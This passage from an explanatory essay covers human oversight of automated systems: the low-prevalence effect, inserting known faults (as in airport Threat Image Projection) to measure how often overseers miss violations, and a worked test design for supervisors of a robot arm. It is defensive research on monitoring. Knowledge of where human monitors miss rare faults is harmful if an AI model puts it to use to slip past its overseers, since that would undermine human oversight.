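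Oversight also requires more authority than the ability to press a stop button. In the radiology example, the radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a committee can restrict use of the tool to certain patients. If the supervisor of the cup-clearing arm can stop a run but nobody reviews the stops and changes the policy, the arm may make the same approach the next day. Dividing oversight among several people can also create gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two overseers would leave responsibility to the other.

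The framework is a way to look for weak points, developed through expert discussion. Its template was tried in four fields, but the trials did not measure whether overseers caught more faults as a result.

### Hiding known faults in ordinary work

A better estimate would come from adding known faults to people's normal work at a low rate, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard need further training. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how many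 threats screeners miss.

Such tests can change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had 81 students search for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one part of the experiment, they added extra trials that contained a target. People found 74.4% of the rare targets in the ordinary trials of that part, compared with 68.7% without the extra trials. The improvement was clear for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials (70.5% to 78.9%) but not significant for the other (66.9% to 69.9%). If an organisation tests its staff only with grippers that come too close to people, the staff may get better at noticing those but still miss elbows that come too close.

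The case for adding known faults to measure detection is stronger than the case for adding them to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known faults did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

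For the cup-clearing arm, suppose trained staff at a company review 1,000 recorded rollouts a day. Engineers could add five recordings a day in which the arm comes within half a metre of a dummy. The dummy would also have to appear in recordings of safe behaviour, so that staff couldn't identify violations just by spotting it. After 20 working days, the staff would have reviewed 100 known violations, about 0.5% of all the recordings. If they caught 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate would be roughly 50% to 70%.

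The company would also need to record false alarms. Ordinary rollouts may contain real violations, so someone would have to check all flagged rollouts and a random sample of the rest against accurate distance measurements. The staff should know that they are being tested, but should not learn the result of each test until the measurement is over. To isolate the effect of rarity, engineers could set aside a random half of the violations and show them in a separate session where half of the recordings contain a violation. In a live version, the company would also record whether the supervisor stopped the arm and how quickly.

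Anthropic's test of dangerous commands had some of these features, but it did not take place during people's ordinary work. It is unclear whether anyone has run a full test of this kind on people who supervise robots for a living.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) offers a partial comparison. Sixty people each supervised either a highly competent robot or an incompetent one, and together made over 1,950 corrections across 3,840 attempts to pick up and place objects. When the robot's movements were predictable or made its goal clear, people were more sensitive to possible failures by the competent robot than by the incompetent one. They also tended to correct the competent robot unnecessarily, and more often withheld corrections that the incompetent robot needed.

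If the competent robot failed less often, this result is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts. People may expect more of a robot that usually succeeds, or may tire of correcting one that keeps failing. The study had only ten people in each condition, and some of its analyses treated repeated trials by the same person as independent. Each person also saw an average of 64 attempts, and a robot that commits violations in 1% of attempts would have about an even chance of committing none in that many.
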